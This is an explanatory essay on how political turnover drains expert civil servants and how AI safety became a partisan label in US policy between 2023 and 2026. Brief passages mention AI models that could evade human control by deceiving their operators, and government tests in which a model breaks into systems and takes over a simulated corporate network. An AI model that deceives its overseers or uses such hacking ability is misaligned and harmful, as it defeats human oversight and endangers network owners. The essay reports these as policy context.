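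Suppose the flood engineer from the earlier example is a zealot, and that studying the river takes 11 units of effort. In the first few years, the knowledge brings the engineer 6 units of satisfaction from better flood defenses. If the engineer keeps the job, later years bring more say and another 10 units, minus 2 for the higher pay available elsewhere, for a net gain of 8. If p is the probability of keeping the job, studying is worthwhile when 6 + 8p is at least 11, which means p must be at least 62.5%. An engineer who is 90% sure of staying will therefore study the river. If a new government cuts that probability to 50%, the engineer won't study it.

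Job security alone doesn't make studying worth the effort. If the government keeps the engineer but offers no extra say, the later years bring only 6 − 2 = 4 units, so the total is at most 10. I invented these numbers and assumed, for simplicity, that any replacement would know nothing about the river.

In this model, only officials with strong views about policy become experts. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a government can have "politicized competence" or no competence at all. A new government that follows the ally principle will therefore distrust the officials who know the subject, because they have strong views. If it takes away their security and influence, it gets officials who know less rather than neutral experts.

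Some governments may sensibly accept the loss of expert staff. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a legislature whose goals are far enough from its officials' does better with clerks who just follow instructions. The model also predicts that experts have more reason to stay if their replacements would lack expertise, so a wave of departures could persuade some committed officials not to leave. But the model has no elections, so it applies to a change of government only if the new leaders reduce officials' security or influence.

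### Who leaves after an election

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied records of about 3.5 million civilian employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011. They excluded political appointees, nearly all of whom leave with the president who chose them. They compared departures in a new president's first year with departures in other years, allowing for age, occupation, agency and local unemployment. They also used experts' ratings of each agency as liberal, moderate or conservative to test whether more people left when the president's ideology was opposed to their agency's.

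| Career staff | Average yearly departures | Change in a new president's first year | Change when agency and president lean opposite ways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior executives | 8.0% | +1.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Supervisors | 5.5% | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Upper grades (13–15) | 4.4% | slightly lower | +0.1 points |
| All staff | 6.2% | slightly lower | +0.4 points |

Senior executives are the top career managers, who work directly under political appointees. Their departure rate rose from about 7.7% in other years to 9.3% in a new president's first year, or roughly 110 extra departures among 7,000 executives. A five-point fall in local unemployment has about the same effect. Staff in the grades just below them were a little less likely to leave, perhaps because they hoped for their bosses' jobs.

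The paper's figure of a 30.9% increase in turnover describes an extreme case. The model predicts that 19.75% of senior executives in an agency that agreed with the president and was high on the president's agenda would leave over three years with no transition. It predicts 25.85% for an agency that disagreed with a new president and was low on the agenda. That is about six more departures for every 100 executives, and nearly three-quarters would still stay. The loss may matter more than its size suggests, because senior executives are the career staff who most often advise appointees in person.

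Most career staff stay through a change of party. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu confirmed this in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023) by matching personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations for nearly two million federal employees. Democrats made up about 80% of political appointees under Clinton and Obama and about 30% under Bush and Trump, but their share of career staff hardly changed.

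### The effort of those who stay

Spenkuch and his colleagues then looked at how well officials worked under a president of the other party. They chose procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government, because a contract's planned cost can be compared with its final cost. Their data covered 1,079,923 contracts for services and construction outside the Defense Department, handled by 15,187 officers between 2004 and 2019. For each officer, they compared contracts handled under a president of the officer's own party with those handled under a president of the other party.

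When the officer managing a contract worked under the other party's president, the contract's cost rose by about 1% of its initial value. The average overrun was 18.6%, so party accounted for little of it. The effect came mainly from contracts above $25,000, which tend to be more complex and depend more on the officer's effort. Officers had similar workloads under both parties, and in a separate survey, federal employees reported more effort when the president was from their own party. Spenkuch and colleagues conclude that low morale is the most likely explanation.

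Procurement officers carry out policy more than they shape it, so this may understate the effect on a scientist whose whole subject the president dislikes. Surveys of senior officials come closer to that case. In *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit*, Bertelli and Lewis (2013) used a 2007–2008 survey to show that federal executives were more likely to plan to leave where senior career staff had little influence over policy, and less likely if their skills were specific to the agency.

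*The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences* (Richardson 2017) defines politicization as concentrating influence over policy among political appointees, and finds that it increases turnover and reduces investment in expertise. In a later article, Richardson surveyed federal executives and found that those who disagreed with their appointees were more likely to think their agency was politicized. Executives who thought so were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. Gailmard and Patty predict this behavior, although unhappy executives may also be quicker to see their agency as politicized.

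*Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* examines Israeli officials during their government's attempt to curb the Supreme Court and replace legal advisers with political appointees. Those who saw this as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave, and less likely to speak up or put effort into their work. In *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, the public policy scholar Don Moynihan warns that politicization reduces the flow of "factual but uncongenial information". A minister who hears no bad news may then assume that things are going well.

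### The losses of 2025

In late January 2025 the Trump administration emailed more than two million federal employees an offer to stop work and be paid until the end of September. It told those who stayed that "we cannot give you full assurance regarding the certainty of your position", according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the administration. In the flood engineer's terms, the email lowered p for almost the entire workforce. About 154,000 people accepted the offer. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, said about 317,000 employees left in 2025 and 68,000 were hired.

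The journal *Science* found from the government's personnel records that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health left federal jobs in 2025, about 14% of those employed at the end of 2024. No agency publishes an official count. Some would have left anyway, since about 6% of all staff left in an average year in Bolton and colleagues' data. At 14 research agencies, departures outnumbered new hires by 11 to one. At most of these agencies, the most common reasons for leaving were retirement and resignation.

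The Partnership for Public Service's *The politicization of federal leadership* reports that the number of career senior executives fell by 30% in under two years, even after counting any replacements. In Bolton and colleagues' extreme case, about 26% left over three years, and the government could replace them as they left. Some of the executives in the recent fall were forced out, so voluntary departures explain only part of it.

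The administration has also created a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which the Partnership for Public Service expects to strip job protection from tens of thousands of employees in roles that influence policy. Supporters argue that voters cannot remove career officials, so an elected president should be able to. The procurement study gives this argument some support, since officers did slightly worse work under a president they probably had not voted for. But the study compared the same officers' work under different presidents, so it does not show that a newly hired supporter would do better than an experienced opponent.

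### The cybersecurity agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian computer networks in the United States. Trump signed the law that created it in 2018, and two years later it came to be seen as partisan. Trump fired its director, Chris Krebs, whom he had appointed, after Krebs defended the security of the 2020 election. Republicans also accused the agency of censorship because it had passed reports of false posts about elections to social media companies. The lawsuit that Bhattacharya joined named CISA as a defendant.

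Helping to police false posts was a small part of CISA's work, and the agency had stopped passing on reports of such posts before the 2022 election. Critics could fairly question whether a security agency should have that role, but they seldom claimed that its warnings about software flaws were wrong. The White House still cited censorship in 2025 when it proposed cutting about $491 million from the agency's budget.

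CISA had about 3,400 employees in January 2025 and about 2,400 by that December. The administration fired about 130 recent hires early on, and a court ordered it to rehire them. Most of those who left for good resigned or retired early. CISA lost a larger share of its career senior executives, whose number has fallen by more than half since December 2024, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Mission at risk*, although an agency of this size has few of them.

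The government chose to end some of the work. In January 2025 it dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, an advisory body that was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. CISA then stopped paying for a center where election officials shared warnings about attacks. In September it also stopped paying for a similar center for state and local governments, and that center began charging its members. Other work lost its leaders, as when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek resigned in April 2025. They had led a campaign to persuade software makers to remove flaws before selling their products.

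AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software, so somebody has to decide which ones to fix first. CISA does part of this sorting for the country. It pays for the catalog that gives each publicly known flaw its own number, so that everyone can refer to the same one. It also lists the flaws that attackers are already using and sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix them. In April 2025 the contract for the catalog came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it.

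CISA has kept both jobs going with fewer people, and AI tools may help it sort the reports as well as add to them. The tools are less able to replace an official who knows which water utility still runs old equipment and whom to call there. The government also needs people who can judge what an AI company reports about its own models, but its AI testing body lost staff in 2025 too.

### Why rebuilding takes longer than cutting

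Senior executives who answered a survey by the political scientists David Lewis and Mark Richardson had spent 18 years in government on average, according to Good Authority's *Trump could dramatically reshape the civil service if he wanted to*. An office of 100 experts who average 10 years' experience has 1,000 years in total. If 30 people with 18 years each leave, it loses 540 of those years. The office can look fully staffed within a year by hiring 30 beginners, but 100 people gain only 100 years of experience a year, so it needs more than five years to get back to 1,000, even if nobody else leaves. The remaining experts must also train the beginners, and new cybersecurity staff may wait months for a clearance.

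Some people the government wants to hire will not apply. *How Polarization and Democratic Backsliding Affect Public Sector Recruitment* describes studies in Israel in which potential officials mostly did not want to work under politicians they distrusted. Some planned to work for nonprofits, consulting firms or local government until the government changed, and others gave up on public service. Those who wait may come back, but their experience from those years will be in a different job.

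A new president can restore job protection by order, but the next one can withdraw it, and a young scientist deciding whether to spend ten years on an obscure subject has to consider both possibilities. Gailmard and Patty point out that American civil servants gained job security in stages. The Pendleton Act of 1883 set up the framework, and presidents extended the protection by order over the following decades. Moynihan reports that the Post Office improved once it had a civil service system because fewer people left, especially in election years.

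## How AI safety acquired a party label

Career officials who keep their jobs can still lose influence if a new government associates their whole subject with the other party. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or loss of human control, acquired a partisan reputation in about two years, while climate science took more than a decade.

### A subject without a party

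At first, neither American party was identified with AI safety. If anything, Republicans were more worried about AI. From 2021 they were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*.

Republicans were less keen on regulation, but their support was growing too. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap between them. Officials from the two parties mostly expected the same effects from AI but disagreed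 more about remedies.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why AI had stayed out of party politics for so long and what might draw it in. Starting in December 2021, they emailed all 7,355 US state legislators and got replies from 129, in 44 states. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that they would be easy to handle.

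### What sets off party loyalties

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four possible triggers of partisanship: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the subject is grouped with.

In Idaho, redefining the problem helped pass a law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. A Republican legislator proposed the bill in 2019, and its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the bias was theoretical. The sponsor then shifted the emphasis to secrecy, because nobody outside the companies could see how the software weighed each factor. He dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. It also had the support of the powerful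 bail insurance industry, which loses business when judges release people without bail.

In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later the legislature tried a different tool for the same problem, an amendment requiring some of these employers to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants. It had no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. In the survey, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI. That is awkward for advisers, because the parties disagree about having expert offices inside government.

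The parties' views of AI also depended on the policy area. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%. Someone who wants a bill to pass can therefore try to attach it to a less divisive subject, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

They warn that early agreement may have been partly an illusion. A Republican might vote for a notice requirement because it implicitly approves of using AI in hiring, and a Democrat might vote for it as a first step toward stricter rules.

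### Two bills in Colorado

Colorado's legislature debated two AI bills a year apart, with very different results. The 2021 bill aimed to stop insurers' pricing software from discriminating against protected groups. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

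The 2022 bill paused purchases of facial recognition tools by police and public schools and set rules for their use. Six academics gave evidence, more than any other kind of witness, and all supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. The bill was strict, but some Republicans voted for it, including some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

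The survey partly supports the idea that the scientists kept party politics out. Republicans ranked academics lower than Democrats did as people to listen to on AI in general, but on AI's ethical and social implications, both parties on average ranked them second out of seven groups.

However, the bills differed in other ways. The first regulated an established private industry, and the second restrained government agencies whose own people disagreed about it. A legislator who dislikes regulating business could have voted against the first and for the second without hearing from any professor. Race dominated the insurance debate but was only one of several concerns about facial recognition.

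The study has other limits. Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all legislators. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so 70% of Democrats, for example, means about 30 people. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any bill that a party fight killed. The study is therefore better evidence of how partisanship can start than of how often it does.

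### Who paid the advisers

After ChatGPT appeared, members of Congress wanted to understand AI but had few staff who did. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was filling the gap by paying the salaries of fellows in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks. Horizon had started with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

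Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement see human extinction from AI as one of the most important risks to prevent. The movement's best-known donor had been Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that extreme risks were distracting Congress from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked how likely the predicted disasters were and on what basis anyone claimed to know. Both thought that licensing AI developers, which several of the funded experts recommended, would protect the leading companies from competition, a form of regulatory capture. Open Philanthropy had given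 OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation's program officer for AI policy sat on Anthropic's board.

Open Philanthropy replied that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and leave small ones alone. A license required only for very expensive models costs a start-up nothing today, but it could be an obstacle if the start-up later tries to catch up. The companies were divided. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

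Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes, while also valuing ideological diversity. A senator's constituents had good reason to want to know this.

None of these complaints was about a party. Horizon's fellows worked for two Republican and two Democratic senators who were shaping AI policy. The licensing proposal came from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The sharpest critics wanted more regulation of existing AI, and Venkatasubramanian had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. But later opponents could use the story's list of names and the fact that the money came from one source, Moskovitz, who had also spent tens of millions of dollars helping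 to elect Democrats.

At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order also covered discrimination, workers' rights and consumer protection. Judging by the Idaho and Illinois cases, this combination was risky because it linked dangerous AI to subjects on which the parties had disagreed for decades. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

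### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to make AI developers take precautions against catastrophes. A later version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded.

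The state senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, with Republican support. The public fight that followed also crossed party lines. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump, supported the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, and her fellow California Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna opposed it.

Opponents made serious arguments. A company that lets anyone download its model cannot control what people do with it afterwards, so a law that held it responsible for their changes might make it stop releasing models. Many academics and small companies depend on these open models. Scott Wiener changed the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer still controlled, but critics still worried about liability. They also argued that a model's cost is a poor guide to its danger.

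The charge of regulatory capture fit this bill poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, though they were the kind of companies it would supposedly have protected. Anthropic suggested changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September, before the presidential election. He objected that it covered large models even in low-risk uses while ignoring small ones that might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on more evidence. He may have had other reasons, since most of these companies have their headquarters in California, but his stated objections were about the bill itself.

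### Vance and Sacks

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Three days later he ordered a review of what agencies had done under it.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The first summit in the series, hosted in 2023 by Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had been called the AI Safety Summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company. Academics to the left of the AI companies had made much the same point in 2023.

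In October 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A few weeks later, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. He also cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

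Weiss-Blatt's map is good evidence that a few donors pay for much of the AI safety field, but it doesn't show that they created the public's distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers these donors emphasize. Pew's findings are also hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory, because a campaign paid for by donors to Democrats would be unlikely to frighten Republicans first.

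### Punished but not championed

Soon after the Paris speech, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the advisers of 2023 had succeeded because politicians knew they understood little about AI. An expert who could explain the technology could attach a recommendation to the explanation. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and an expert no longer looked neutral because an aide could quickly look up which side the expert had taken on SB 1047.

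Leicht also thinks that AI safety had none of the usual sources of political strength. Polls showed that voters liked safety rules, but few ranked them among their priorities. The rules had too many political and economic downsides for the quiet bipartisan deals that Congress makes on subjects that get little attention. Safety had no party behind it either. Leicht calls it "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but not enough for Democrats to pass it when they win. Democrats said little when Vance disowned the word "safety" and did little to protect Biden's order or the government's new AI testing body.

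Much of this fits the record. Biden's party had written the order, but Democrats had also helped to kill SB 1047, so AI safety had acquired the party's opponents without gaining reliable support from Democrats. Leicht offers little direct evidence that staff rejected particular experts because of SB 1047, though it would be ordinary for staff to guess at an adviser's goals from their position on the bill.

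Some advocates hoped to escape the label by talking about "AI security" instead. Leicht doubted that this would fool anyone if the same people came back with the same proposals.

The label had become more complicated by 2026. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft law by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had once mocked the idea of "an army of evil robots". The draft would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and, in exchange, stopped states from making many rules of their own. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the coalition opposing such limits on the states included both Democratic activists and people from the populist right.

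Both sides of the AI safety debate also spent money on elections. By Leicht's account, safety donors spent about $19 million on Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York, which he lost. Leicht fears that if people equate "safety" with a few organizations that have similar donors, opponents can easily attack the whole subject by attacking those organizations. Some candidates had already decided not to talk about AI.

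### Arguments and accusations

The critics' objections fall into two groups. Some address what the advisers said:

- *The evidence was weak.* Venkatasubramanian's questions about probability were fair, especially in 2023, when the case for extreme risks relied heavily on forecasts.
- *The rules would hurt open models and small companies.* This objection concerns the remedy. It could be right even if the danger is real.
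- *China would gain.* So could this one. It says that slowing down has a cost, but does not say how dangerous the technology is.

Other objections concern the advisers' donors, movement and friends at AI companies. These ties are good reasons to check the advisers' claims, but they don't make the claims false. The charge of regulatory capture can be about the policy or the advisers. An economist can test the prediction that a license would keep out new companies. Saying that the advisers want the license for that reason is an accusation about motive, and the license would have the same effects whatever their motive.

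The dispute over AI safety could have been argued on the merits. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several AI language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests mainly disagreed about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can help answer such questions, although podcast guests may argue differently from people advising a government.

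Before the 2024 election, AI safety advocates lost influence mainly because of arguments on the merits. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he said that fear alone could not justify a law, and that he wanted to know what specific harm it would prevent. Lieu, Newsom and Pelosi were all Democrats, so they had no partisan reason to reject a Democratic senator's bill or the advice behind a Democratic president's order. Lobbying by companies such as IBM and Meta helped spread these arguments, so both sides had financial backing.

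After the election the party label mattered more. The weaknesses of SB 1047 cannot explain why the administration revoked a different policy on its first day and reviewed the results afterwards, and nobody had shown in the meantime that the risks were imaginary. The administration had an argument about competition with China, which the Chinese company DeepSeek strengthened by releasing a powerful open model that same January. But Vance and Sacks criticized the people giving the warnings, accusing them of hand-wringing and fear-mongering. Arguments had already defeated particular proposals, and the label then made it easy to dismiss the people behind those proposals, even on matters nobody had rebutted.

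### Has the label stuck?

Polls by party mostly show less Republican opposition to AI safety than we would expect by now if voters saw it as a Democratic cause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) summarizes, in Chinese, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters from early October. The online survey *Trump and AI* (2026) covered 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. The table adds Pew's question from June 2025.

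| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Want stricter regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Think AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
| Want limits on building data centers | 69% | 43% | 26 | Reuters/Ipsos |
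| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI* |

Republicans and Democrats differ least in how worried they are about AI and most in their views of the president. Most Republicans want stricter regulation, and the 19-point gap between the parties is close to the 16 points that Hatz and colleagues found among local officials in 2023, although the two surveys put different questions to different groups. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53% of Republicans also said the government had done too little about AI. A July survey found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*.

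Republican voters do not simply follow Trump on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of how he handled AI, and 42% were not sure. The public figures calling for federal action on AI include the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

Polls differ on which party voters trust more on AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gives Democrats a 42% to 29% lead on handling AI, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also has them well ahead. But Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. In the AP-NORC poll the parties were nearly tied, at 23% and 21%.

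Question wording explains some of the difference between the two polls. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which probably pushed some respondents to choose a side. Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead on AI was also about the same as the party's 12-point lead in the race for the House, so it may reflect general annoyance with Republicans. Even among party members, only about half told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

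The clearest partisan disagreement is over China. In a Politico poll from September, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind China. Trump's voters put more weight on staying ahead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). A Republican politician can therefore oppose a slowdown without dismissing voters' fears.

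So the party label has stuck to particular organizations, donors and policies much more than to concern about AI. But concern doesn't guarantee influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI, told Reuters that AI was not most Americans' top issue and should not be, which supports Leicht's point about priorities.

Views on who should act also depend on who is in power. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more skeptical than Republicans that the federal government could regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. Democrats still wanted regulation, but Trump now controlled the agencies that would carry it out.

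## AI safety advice inside government, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the US government's one small office for testing advanced AI models. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2026 the office lost two leaders in three months and had to stop publishing most of its findings. During the same months, the administration adopted the policy the office existed to carry out, testing powerful models before their release.

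### Biden's order and the institute

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Developers had to tell the government how they protected these models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. Biden made this compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense. The order listed three dangers: models that could help amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, and models that could evade human control through deception.

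Days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that are mostly voluntary. The institute could not block a model or fine a company. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute examine their models before release. Its early work, according to NIST's website, included a joint test with its British counterpart and draft guidance to help developers find and reduce risks.

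The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His follow-up order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, directed officials to "suspend, revise, or rescind" any action taken under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy. The institute survived the review, perhaps because Biden's order had never mentioned it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and its future was unclear until June.

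Lutnick announced the new name on June 3 in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This fails as a reply to the institute, whose agreements and guidance were all voluntary. Under the new name, staff would still make voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified tests for threats to national security. They would also assess foreign AI systems and help to resist foreign regulation of American technology. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

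The statement did contain one argument, which was that CAISI should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Critics of AI safety had asked in 2023 what evidence supported the more extreme forecasts. An office that looks only for demonstrable dangers will make fewer claims it cannot support, but it may also be late to notice a model that deceives its operators.

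### Britain drops the word too

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. On February 14, 2025, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

The same government and minister had been in office in London for seven months, so the change of power that might explain the new name is the one in Washington. Three days before the renaming, at the Paris summit where Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. British ministers wanted good relations with Trump, which gave them a reason to prefer his vocabulary. But security threats already made up much of the institute's work, so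 Kyle may have thought the new name more accurate.

Whatever the reason, the British institute did not suffer for it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the British testers had found in their 2026 models, but none that CAISI had found. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, so it has a leaning of its own. But the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar comparison, putting the American budget at $10 million a year and about an eighth of the British one. (Transformer also counts a loan, which brings the American total to about $15 million.)

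Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes within four months of each other. The British institute kept its funding and its access to ministers, so the name change cannot explain what happened to the American one.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave only about 40 organizations access. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes the British institute's tests of the model. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

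In a longer test called "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply more to badly protected companies than to well-protected ones.

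The administration changed course within weeks. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing had therefore continued through the revocation and the name change. Developers often provided versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could measure capabilities that safeguards might hide. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new policy a sharp change from the White House's emphasis on fast innovation. But the Commerce Department soon deleted its web page about the three new agreements without explanation, as TNW's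 *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported.

Trump signed a new executive order on June 2, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The table compares it with Biden's order.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What developers do | Report safety tests, by law | Offer early access, if they choose |
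| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations in training | Those the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) judges advanced enough at hacking |
| Dangers | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who designs the tests | NIST, in public guidelines | The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, in a classified benchmark |
| Early access | None required | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |

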